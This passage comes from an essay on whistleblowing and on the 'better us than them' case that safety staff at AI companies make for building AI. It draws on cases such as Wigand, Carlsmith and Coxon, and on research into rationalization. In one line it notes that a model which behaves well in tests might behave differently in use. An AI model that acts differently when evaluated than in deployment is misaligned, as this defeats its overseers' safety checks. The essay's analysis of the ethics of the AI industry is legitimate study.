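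Evidence made a large difference to whether people believed those who spoke out. Attacks on Wigand's character could have discredited his word alone, but not the company's own papers. Parnas did not need secret documents because any computer scientist could check his argument. Dennett had neither new documents nor a technical proof, and Shell could answer her with a statement of its targets.

People's roles affect what they know and how much they would lose by refusing or resigning. As head of research, Wigand saw reports that a laboratory technician would not have seen. Parnas and Dennett could each give up one source of work and stay in their profession, which would have been harder for Ruquist.

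People were also more likely to refuse in the laboratory when they had allies. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, 65 per cent of participants obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks, up to the highest level. When two other people in the room, secretly working for Milgram, refused to continue, only 10 per cent went that far.

Money also appears to affect whether employees report. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, and 14 per cent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that many employees who stayed silent had something to report and couldn't afford to. Employees in most contested industries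 can't earn such a reward, because the conduct critics object to is legal.

These findings suggest that circumstances explain who speaks out better than character does, though circumstances such as salary are also easier to measure. Character may also determine what people do when they have an opportunity to act. Many professors advised the missile-defence programme or took its money, but few resigned.

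### The people nobody hears about

Famous cases are a misleading sample of those who act, because whistleblowers who failed or were mistaken are easy to forget. Wigand is famous partly because the states suing the cigarette companies won a settlement worth about $206 billion. If they had lost, he might be known, if at all, as a difficult executive with a grudge.

The risk of retaliation is hard to estimate for the same reason. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82 per cent of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, pushed out or given different duties. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees, about a third of those who thought others knew they had reported something said they had faced threats or reprisals. The employees in the Dyck study had exposed major frauds, while the survey included people with ordinary complaints. An engineer who judges her risk from films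 about whistleblowers will probably overestimate the risk of sending her manager a memo, but perhaps not the risk of giving an interview on national television.

Successful objections inside a company seldom become famous. In the 1970s Parnas thought a new navy computer was badly designed, and he spent several years working with scientists at a navy laboratory to get it cancelled. This took longer than his resignation in 1985 and perhaps achieved more, but hardly anybody has heard of it. To outsiders, he would have looked like any other paid navy consultant.

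### Letters and resignations at AI companies

At AI companies, the fear of losing money also discouraged people from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy there, refused to sign although he believed this would cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, the company dropped the condition, and he kept the shares.

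In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees, nearly all from OpenAI, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", six of them anonymously. The signers asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to set up anonymous ways to report concerns to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They noted that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

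More than 1,100 employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, which made signing much safer. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signers included Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The letter said that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition made it hard for companies to do this alone.

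Signing a letter that one's own chief executive has also signed takes little courage, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what the signers would give up. But employees can learn from it that many colleagues share their concern. In the market experiments, people underestimated how much others cared about the donations they were destroying, and an open letter can correct that kind of mistake.

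Jacob Coxon went further and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. The 27-year-old British researcher had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* says that he had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. He found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. Unlike Wigand, who left tobacco believing that his employer had deceived him, Coxon resigned from a company he thought was honest.

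Coxon granted that his departure would not slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. His resignation added an insider's warning to those of others. In the thread translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. This is a sensible answer to the replacement excuse, because a researcher who can't stop the work alone may still help bring about an agreement to stop it. It is not yet clear whether his resignation will have that effect.

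He also left the industry, so no rival gained his skills. NDTV reported that he gave up unvested shares. As far as published reports show, he disclosed no confidential information, so his act was more like Dennett's publicly explained resignation than Wigand's disclosure.

### What the law protects

California has since closed part of the gap that the "Right to Warn" signers described. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

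The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might fall outside it. It applies to reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to interviews with journalists. In the European Union, whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees too, and in some circumstances it allows public disclosure, but the person has to be reporting a breach of the law.

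Neither law helps someone who simply refuses to build a system she thinks is dangerous. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) argues that developers who object risk being replaced, and that a binding professional code like medicine's would protect them. If everyone qualified to do the work followed the same code, the company could not find a replacement. But AI developers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence to practise, so a company could hire people who had never accepted the code.

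### Staying with the same belief

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but did not resign. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for making superintelligent systems safe.

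Hubinger's reply shows that someone can stay without denying the harm his industry may do. He also did not treat Coxon as a traitor, although Monin and colleagues' results might suggest that he would. He may stay because he thinks he can make the technology safer, because he likes the work and the pay, or for all of these reasons, and we can't tell which from his statement. The motives of people who leave are also hard to know, since exhaustion or a quarrel with a manager can lead someone to resign on principle. To judge either of them, we would need to know what difference Hubinger makes by staying and what Coxon could have done if he had stayed.

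## The "better us than them" case made by safety staff at AI companies

People who stay at an AI company despite fears like Hubinger's usually defend the choice with the "better us than them" case. Sam Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed.

### How the companies put it

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). In the same email he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the people building it would get "startup-like compensation" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). OpenAI launched that December.

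These lines give no reason to think that Google would be careless. Anyone who trusts themselves more than the existing companies can use the same argument to start another one, and each new company adds a competitor to the race. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says they founded the company because AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and because "we aren't confident it will go well".

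Anthropic trains its AI model, Claude, partly on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic admits that it is developing a technology it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. It calls this a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the field to those who care less about safety.

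Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the fullest version of this case in three essays. One of them, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". Another, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Amodei proposes a middle way, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

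Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained how this race is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that rivals can adopt them. It also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He claims that a company run this way can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field.

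The "them" in this argument was Google in 2015, but by 2026 it had become careless developers and authoritarian states. An American law could slow Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together, so someone who fears only American rivals should want such a law more than another American company. The law would not bind a foreign government, so only the fear of a determined foreign rival gives a careful company a reason to keep building after its domestic competitors have agreed to stop.

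### Three claims about one company

People who make this case often run together three claims:

- the company's existence makes the world safer;
- a safety employee's work there makes the world safer;
- the work of an engineer who makes its models more capable also makes the world safer.

Amodei defends Anthropic's existence by comparing the world with the company to the world without it. His defense holds only if rivals would build equally dangerous systems almost as soon without Anthropic, and if its good influence on them outweighs any speedup it causes in AI development. Nobody has measured how much longer rivals would take to build those systems without Anthropic.

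A safety employee can do good even at a company that should not exist, as Caroline Dennett may have done by helping to prevent accidents on Shell's oil rigs. But a safety employee at a good company does no extra good if someone else would have done her job just as well. A missile engineer uses the same reasoning in her own defense when she argues that her replacement would do as much harm. To justify her job with the "better us than them" case, a safety employee therefore has to believe that rivals could easily replace her company and that her company could not easily replace her. Both may be true, but they need separate evidence.

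The "better us than them" case is hardest to make for engineers who make the models more capable. Carlsmith points out in a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that an employee will, to a first approximation, strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. Safety staff can try to change the company's direction, but these engineers' job is mostly to make it move faster. If the company does more harm than good, so do they, unless they use their positions for something else. Even if the company does more good than harm, speeding it up may reduce the good it does. Amodei's argument for staying near the front, that leaders have more influence, justifies some of this work, but his warning about building too fast implies that it doesn't justify all of it.

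### Joe Carlsmith's reasons

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, before joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and constitution. In a November 2025 essay about the move, he estimates a double-digit percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in that, and that everyone who works there should face this directly.

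Carlsmith also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which he summarizes as getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem for us. In his view, the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk. He writes that the "only viable justifications" for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it instead. He adds that people can misuse this replacement claim, for instance if they mainly want to be involved.

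Carlsmith therefore depends on the replacement claim more than Amodei does. If every rival reliably agreed to stop, he would have no justification left for building superintelligence now, whereas Amodei could still point to the diseases that AI might cure.

Carlsmith also considers the objection that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by going ahead but all would be better off if everyone stopped. The ten chemists faced the same dilemma, and made nerve gas because each expected the others to. If the companies reason alike, each should perhaps do what it wants them all to do. Carlsmith replies that some actors in the race say things that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so they would not match Anthropic's restraint.

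This is the right kind of answer, but he does not name these actors in the essay, and people's stated intentions can change. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei proposed slowing down in September 2026. A favourable response is not a commitment, but it is a reason to find out whether these two rivals would refuse a joint limit.

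Anyone who relies on the replacement claim should welcome a ban, as the chemists should have. Carlsmith does, supporting worldwide restraint until people understand much better how to build superintelligence safely. He says a wiser world would not allow any company, Anthropic included, to try building it at present. In *Part 2*, Amodei calls for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, but he describes stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent with his view that the benefits are part of the reason to build AI, but it means the replacement claim is not his whole justification.

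Carlsmith says he would feel worse about a world without Anthropic. He thinks frontier companies are well placed to do certain useful things, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the latest models, sharing the evidence and supporting regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He also warns that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic should ask what its staff would be doing instead, and he is wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

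He knows people who work on safety at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic, and thinks they are right to do so. He has the same intuition about people he knows at Anthropic, including Hubinger, so he does not rest his decision on the company being good for the world. The logic is sound, because a harmful organization can contain useful jobs. But his evidence is an intuition about people he knows and evidently respects, and it is hard to be objective about whether such people should resign. He recognizes that the argument works only if the intuition is reliable.

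Whether Carlsmith himself should take the job depends on what else he could do. He thinks his background suits him especially well to writing the constitution, but chooses not to explain how he compared it with other work. A commenter on the essay suggested that he could achieve more as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Carlsmith had argued that people inside AI companies can also promote restraint, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger, but that general argument does not show which role would suit him better.

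The same commenter said the essay read like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused the writer of tying himself in knots over something he knew was wrong. Another commenter replied that the writer simply judged the arguments differently. The accusation is unfair if its only evidence is that he stated the objections well. Whether he was rationalizing depends on what he would have done if his replies to those objections had failed, which readers can't observe.

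If Carlsmith concludes that joining Anthropic was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave, though he thinks he is more likely to leave for better work elsewhere. He would see it as a strong reason to go if the job kept him from doing roughly as much public writing as he wants, which he can check fairly easily. He gives no similarly checkable condition for leaving because of danger. He thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would, but does not say what should make it do so. The tobacco executive Gerald Long's promise to quit was just as vague. Carlsmith is more credible than Long because he already accepts that the danger is serious, but this also makes it harder to say what further bad news would change his mind.

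### Bandura's mechanisms in these texts

The table shows whether the eight mechanisms of moral disengagement appear in the company texts and in Carlsmith's essay. It also covers the disparagement of critics, which White, Bandura and Bero found in industry documents, and the replacement claim. "Present" means the language appears in the text, whether or not the claim is true.

| Mechanism | Altman, Anthropic and Amodei | Carlsmith |
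|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Present: "ensure that the world safely makes the transition" | Present: "help the transition to advanced AI go well" |
| Euphemistic labelling | Unclear: "race to the top" | Absent: "destroying the entire future of the human species" |
| Advantageous comparison | Present: "someone other than Google" | Present: "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case" |
| Displacement of responsibility | Unclear: "if powerful AI is coming regardless" | Absent: "everyone who chooses to work there should face this fact" |
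| Diffusion of responsibility | Unclear: "across the industry, including at Anthropic" | Unclear: "Anthropic's marginal role" |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Absent: "could have caused catastrophic damage" | Absent: "significant (read: double-digit) probability" |
| Dehumanization | Absent | Absent |
| Attribution of blame to victims | Absent | Absent |
| Disparaging critics | Present: "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" | Unclear: "overly purist/deontological/fastidious" |
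| Replacement claim | Present: "If it's going to happen anyway" | Present: "someone else will develop it anyways instead" |

Several of these codes are debatable. Carlsmith probably uses "marginal" as economists do, for the difference one more company makes. If so, he is not playing down Anthropic's share. Amodei wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which comes closer to playing them down than anything in his September essay.

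Amodei aimed his remark about religion and science fiction at some of the people who had warned most loudly about AI in 2023 and 2024. In his critical commentary *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the remark lowers the standing of anyone much more worried than Amodei. He also thought Amodei was in effect committing himself to racing by saying others would go ahead regardless.

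The two columns are not independent evidence. *What Even Is This Timeline*, a commentary on the constitution, treats Carlsmith as one of the constitution's authors, so he helped write one of the company texts. He also showed his essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he says he speaks only for himself.

As the table shows, the writers justify the work morally and compare themselves with worse rivals but also state the possible harm openly, which is an unusual combination. People who justify their work this way can admit that it is dangerous and still be proud of it, and the danger may even make them prouder. Carlsmith does not sound proud. He writes that part of him feels "heavier" about the job, and that this is not a game humanity is ready to play. If he means it, he still censures himself for doing the work.

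### Likenesses to nuclear, oil and tobacco staff

The Manhattan Project's enemy changed from Germany to Japan during the project, and the rival named in the AI argument has likewise changed from Google to authoritarian states. Different people made the two versions of the AI argument, so the change does not show that anyone swapped one reason for another. But the test for the Los Alamos physicists is still useful, because someone who joined an AI company because of Google can ask whether she would join today because of China.

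Curiosity kept many of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos. Carlsmith says that expecting to "learn a ton" about how companies build AI plays an important role in his choice. He wants this knowledge partly to improve his work on safety, which makes it a better reason than Rotblat's colleagues had, but the job would also attract a curious philosopher who was wrong about its benefits.

The oil employee who preferred international companies to state-owned ones expected investors to push the international companies to be more responsible. Amodei similarly relies on recruits, customers and the media to reward safe practices, through what he calls "market-like forces". But investors later pushed some oil companies back towards fossil fuels. AI companies' customers could also reward visible kinds of safety, such as a model that behaves politely, more than expensive precautions against a disaster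 that has not happened yet.

Like William Farone at Philip Morris, Carlsmith also depends on executives. He can improve the constitution, but other people decide how fast Anthropic trains its next model and when to release it.

### Differences from those industries

The cigarette companies denied in public what Farone's colleagues discussed at work, whereas Amodei and Carlsmith publish their warnings under their own names. Many of the oil industry's climate specialists also acknowledged the harm, but only in confidential interviews. Livermore's designers could admit how destructive their bombs were because they were sure nobody would use them. Staff at AI companies can't say the same of their models, which are sold to the public.

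AI staff may also have more power than oil staff to make the product itself safer, because, as Amodei argues, an AI model's danger depends partly on how developers train it, test it and restrict its use. But low-tar cigarettes also looked safer by the industry's own test, and a model that behaves well in tests might behave differently in use.

The harm from AI is much less certain than the harm from tobacco, where researchers can count the deaths. This makes the "better us than them" case for AI companies harder to prove or refute.

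Safety staff would also die if AI caused human extinction, whereas a cigarette chemist can choose not to smoke. Sharing the danger makes the staff less likely to be indifferent to it. But it doesn't show that they estimate it well, any more than it did for nuclear weapons designers, who faced the same risk of nuclear war as everyone else.

Carlsmith is freer to speak than Wigand was at Brown & Williamson. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he needs its approval only for writing specifically about his work there. He still expects informal pressure, and notes that Anthropic once had secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since dropped.

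### Whether safety work feeds the race

Critics who share the staff's fears say that safety researchers make the race worse by strengthening one of the competitors. Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks more acute, but points out that Anthropic is winning this competition. It is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf also rejects the premise that AI's future is inevitable, arguing that regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

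Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that in Amodei's September plan, the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish what they find. This would let outsiders monitor Anthropic, but slowing down still depended on other companies and governments. Amodei can reply that competitors who agree on a speed limit may break antitrust law, so they need the government's permission. He also says that a coordinated slowdown would let companies keep their commercial position and America keep its lead. This is a good reason to prefer joint action, but a company keeps adding to the race while it waits. In *Part 2*, he reported the first voluntary steps towards a framework that includes pacing.

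Even warnings can add to the race. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) observe in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that when people warn that superintelligence is coming and needs strict regulation, investors may hear only that it is coming. They note that Altman has called Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the longest-standing advocates of slowing AI down, critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Staying silent would not be better, though, because nobody can regulate a danger they have not heard about.

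### Whether it sells products and lends trust

Safety work can also improve the product. If Carlsmith helps to make Claude follow its constitution more reliably, the model may become less dangerous, but it may also sell better, and the extra revenue can pay for more capable models. Amodei wants safety to succeed commercially because otherwise rivals will not copy it. He and his critics agree about this effect but disagree about whether it is a drawback. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too strict about safety work with commercial value, but sees arguments on both sides. A ban on all such work would rule out most methods that a company would willingly use. Work that mainly makes a model more pleasant does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, even if it is called safety work.

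Safety staff also improve the company's reputation. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of Anthropic's responsible practices, and not all of them work on safety. Coxon, for example, joined because of that reputation and then worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows how the safety team can help the company recruit people for the work that the team worries about.

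In the polemical blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) goes further and calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. His evidence is mostly that the warnings come at convenient times. This explanation does not fit Coxon, who reportedly gave up unvested shares, or Carlsmith, who published on the subject for years before he worked at Anthropic. But a sincere warning can still help a company's image.

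Carlsmith tries to limit this effect by stating how far he endorses Anthropic. He is more worried about misaligned AI than he thinks most of its leaders and staff are, and might press harder for regulation. He also worries that the company already employs too much of the field's safety talent, which could make people think alike and reluctant to criticize it, and he accepts that his joining makes this worse. But people who don't read the whole essay, and hear only that someone well known for warning about AI risk has joined Anthropic, may trust the company more than he does.

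Critics also point to financial incentives. In notes on *Core views*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak complains that Anthropic never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, which he expects to push them strongly towards going faster. He writes that any claim that they will resist needs a long justification. Infobae cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company is seeking a valuation of $2 trillion when it goes public. Carlsmith does discuss his own incentives. He plans to live so that he can afford both to leave and to see Anthropic's shares fall, but recognizes that some risk of bias remains. His plan addresses his own dependence on the salary, but not the incentives of the executives who decide when to release a model.

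### Students and other AI professionals

The most careful versions of the argument appear in essays by chief executives and philosophers. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked pay, location and other considerations from first to seventh. Pay had an average rank of 2.31, while ethical concerns came last of the six listed factors, at 5.01.

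The survey asked students which companies they had applied to and how much they minded their work being used for things like military purposes or invasions of privacy. When a student's answers seemed to conflict, it showed them examples of the company's conduct and asked them to explain. Only 55 per cent of these students said the information made them less likely to apply. About a fifth of those who said it would not change their decision put prestige and salary first, and one student wrote that they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

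When students explained how concerned they were, 18 per cent of respondents gave answers that Abdalla and colleagues classified as moral disengagement, the most common type. One student, for example, saw no harm in surveillance because they had nothing to hide. This classification has the same weakness as the questionnaires, since a student may sincerely believe that surveillance is harmless.

Many students also used the replacement excuse. One wrote that if they did not work for a company, it would hire someone from India for very little money, who would produce "infinitely worse stuff". This "better us than them" argument rests only on prejudice about foreign workers, and it shows how easily people assume that their replacement would be worse. Carlsmith at least lists specific things he expects Anthropic to do better than its rivals.

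Like the traders in the market experiments, the students underestimated one another. Thirty per cent of the students were concerned about military use of their labour, but the students thought only 17 per cent of people in their field were.

The survey had a small sample, concerned five large technology companies, and did not ask about human extinction. Its results can't be applied directly to safety staff, who have usually thought about the risks for longer and can often find other well-paid work.

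Working professionals also tend to place responsibility elsewhere. Anthis and colleagues conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Interviewees most often blamed the data for AI's social harms, and they consistently said that other people or institutions should make the difficult trade-offs. One man in a senior AI policy position said his group only gave others the information and let them choose. But one developer insisted that his peers could not use bad data as an excuse, and another interviewee persuaded a government not to automate scholarship decisions, even though his own company stood to get the contract.

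Most of these people worked on ordinary uses of AI, and few were at frontier companies. Unlike them, Carlsmith accepts responsibility for his choice and says what might be wrong with it. But people who publish long essays about whether to take a job are a small, unrepresentative group. They enjoy writing, have thought hard about the question, and expect critics to read closely. A safety researcher who joined because the problems were interesting and the pay was good has little reason to publish an essay about it. To learn how common Carlsmith's reasons are, a researcher would have to interview safety staff in confidence, preferably before they join and again once they own shares.

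## Whether matching a pattern of rationalization discredits the case

Greg Colbourn, who wants an international treaty to rein in the AI companies, accused Joe Carlsmith of tying himself in knots. Commenting on Carlsmith's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he quoted more than a dozen of its passages of objection and doubt, and wrote that its answers to them were much weaker. Richard Yetter Chappell, who said he had no personal stake, leaned towards Carlsmith's side in his reply. Another reader, Michael_PJ, pointed out that Colbourn was both disagreeing with the essay and implying that Carlsmith was rationalizing an immoral decision. Someone could agree with Colbourn about the essay without accepting that Carlsmith was rationalizing.

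Colbourn also quoted an automated review that had graded the essay B minus. Its main complaint was that the essay hardly explored how rationalization might lead many safety researchers "to converge on similar justifications". This extends the accusation from one man to everyone who argues as he does:

1. The "better us than them" case has the form of known rationalizations.
2. Arguments of that form usually come from motive, not from evidence.
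3. So the case is unsound.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a *debunking argument*, because it attacks a belief by explaining where the belief came from.

The first premise is partly true. Like people in other contested industries, Carlsmith and the AI companies appeal to a worthy purpose, a worse rival and the claim that someone else would do the work if they didn't. But they don't deny the harm, unlike the cigarette companies, which did so in public.

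### Whether such arguments usually come from motive

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2017), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, report evidence that rationalization is common in ordinary moral thinking, and argue that it is probably pervasive in philosophers' work too. In a blog post, they (2018) describe experiments in which the order and wording of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers as much as they swayed other people. The philosophers were also at least as likely as others to appeal afterwards to a principle that made their manipulated answers look reasonable. Carlsmith's training in philosophy therefore gives him little protection against rationalization.

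Schwitzgebel and Ellis compare rationalization to crime because both need a motive and an opportunity. A well-paid, interesting job supplies the motive. The opportunity exists because nobody knows how fast AI would have developed without Anthropic, so nobody can easily prove its staff wrong.

But the second premise says that such arguments *usually* come from motive, which requires more than showing that they commonly do. The psychologist Tom Stafford titled one commentary on this research *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. The studies of company documents can't show how often such arguments come from motive, because the researchers chose industries already known to be harmful. There is also some evidence against the premise, since the participants in Falk and colleagues' charity experiment do not seem to have invented the belief that they were replaceable.

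A motive doesn't always make a belief worthless, either. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes people who act first and then make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act reasonable, which Cushman calls a useful fiction. Habits, instincts and social norms carry information about what has worked before, and when people invent reasons for what they did, they turn some of that information into beliefs they can reason with. An engineer who stays at a company out of habit might explain that her colleagues are careful, and this might be true, because she has watched them for years without thinking about it. Cushman's defence is much weaker for the claim that her company's existence lowers the risk of a catastrophe, because people haven't had the experience that would build that information into their habits and instincts.

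### What a belief's origin can show

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it is the *genetic fallacy*. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. That memory explains his belief and supports it. If he believed it only because he had bet on a boy, the explanation would not support the belief, but the baby could still be a boy.

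The origin matters more to people who rely on his word. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) describes debunking as inferring, from someone's bias about a claim, that we should put less trust in what they say about it. This is weaker than concluding that the claim is false. Suppose an outsider sees a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic makes the world safer, and raises it to 60 on hearing that several thoughtful employees believe it does. If she learns that they would have believed it whatever the facts were, she should return to 40 per cent, but their motives give her no reason to go lower.

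The more of the case we have to take on trust, therefore, the more a motive to rationalize weakens it. Outsiders can examine for themselves whether some rivals would refuse to stop. But Carlsmith also relies on his intuition that people he knows at Anthropic are right to work there, and he chose not to explain how he compared the job with other work. Readers who suspect him of bias have good reason to discount these parts of the essay, but not the rest.

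### How much a match should change our minds

A match between the AI case and older rationalizations is evidence only if sound cases match less often. The odds that a case is unsound are the chance that it is unsound divided by the chance that it is sound. After we find a match,

posterior odds = prior odds × P(match if unsound) / P(match if sound).

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a defence of contested work has a 50 per cent chance of being unsound, and that people use the replacement claim in 90 per cent of unsound defences and 80 per cent of sound ones. Finding the claim would raise the probability that the defence is unsound to only 53 per cent. Finding a feature that occurs in 60 per cent of unsound defences and 15 per cent of sound ones would raise it to 80 per cent. Not finding the replacement claim would change the probability more than finding it, lowering it to 33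 per cent.

The replacement claim is probably common in sound defences, because anyone with a good reason to do dangerous work before a worse person does it has to mention the worse person. Every version of the "better us than them" case contains the claim, sound or not, so its presence doesn't change the odds that a given version is sound.

Finding more mechanisms of moral disengagement in the case does not discredit it much further. If the worthy purpose, the worse rival and the replacement claim each multiplied the odds by 1.125 and were independent, together they would raise a probability of 50 per cent only to 59 per cent. They aren't independent, because someone who says that a worse rival will build the technology is already making the replacement claim, and nearly always cites a worthy purpose too.

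A critic could reasonably answer that the prior odds should not be even, because people in other industries have said "better us than them" and were mostly wrong. An oil producer's claim to be cleaner than its rivals usually fails once we count the oil that rivals would not have replaced if it had stopped producing, and the Manhattan Project turned out to have little competition from Germany. But Schindler did run his factories better than another manager would have. These are a few cases that people remember because they are striking, so they justify some suspicion but not any particular odds.

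Some features should better distinguish sound defences from unsound ones. Someone who finds a new reason whenever an old one fails is behaving as a rationalizer would, and so is someone who relies on the replacement claim but opposes a ban. Nobody has counted how often sound and unsound defences have these features. But we can expect a difference, because a sincere person loses little by saying what would change her mind, while someone who means to stay whatever happens would be giving critics something to use against her.

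Carlsmith's essay is very candid about the danger, which counts against the idea that he is hiding the harm from himself. But Ballantyne reports psychologists' warning that people who try to argue against their own judgement sometimes end up more convinced of it. A long list of objections may therefore be a sign of an open mind, or part of how someone became comfortable with the decision.

### Critics have motives too

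Colbourn seems to have inferred Carlsmith's motive partly from the weakness of his answers. Ballantyne rejects similar reasoning, in which we conclude that an intelligent, well-informed opponent is biased because we think he is wrong. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss every opponent, however expert.

A better method is to name something that tends to bias people and check whether anything counteracts it. In an example Ballantyne borrows, Aksel's father insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten at a school music contest. We can discount his opinion without being sure that Kirsten was better. But if he is also a professional judge whose training helps him avoid favouritism, we should hesitate to discount it. For Carlsmith, the biasing factors include his pay and his friends at the company. The possible safeguards are his plans to make sure he can still afford to leave and to keep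 talking to people who disagree with him.

People are poor judges of whether such safeguards work on themselves. Ballantyne compares them to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Rechecking her fuel calculations won't tell her, because bad ones would look right to her, so she needs an oxygen detector. Carlsmith wrote that, before joining Anthropic, he had no strong enough reason to mistrust the conclusions he might reach there. That is like the pilot trusting in advance the calculations she will do when short of oxygen. But he had also published his main views beforehand, and these can serve as a kind of detector. If he later thinks the danger is much smaller, readers can ask which evidence changed his mind.

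The same doubts apply to the people who accuse him. Someone who turned down a job at an AI company has a motive to believe that taking one is wrong, and a campaigner for a treaty has a motive to think that insiders achieve little. Ballantyne warns that an accusation of bias can "explode in our hands" if the accuser is also biased. In a study he describes, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed more self-interest to the American president than supporters did. People readily see bias in those they disagree with, but mostly can't detect their own through introspection.

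This *symmetry objection* means that critics can't win the argument by pointing to motives. If we distrust both sides, we need evidence that would be just as good if everyone involved were selfish. We should still discount the word of an employee whose shares could make her rich more than that of someone who comments on a forum, because she has more at stake.

Ballantyne suggests copying institutions in which people with a possible bias step aside, as a journal editor does when a friend submits a paper. An AI company can let people with no shares in it judge whether a model is safe, though it can't hand over every decision.

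### Five tests

The case for a careful company, or for a job in one, should do better on the following tests if it is sound:

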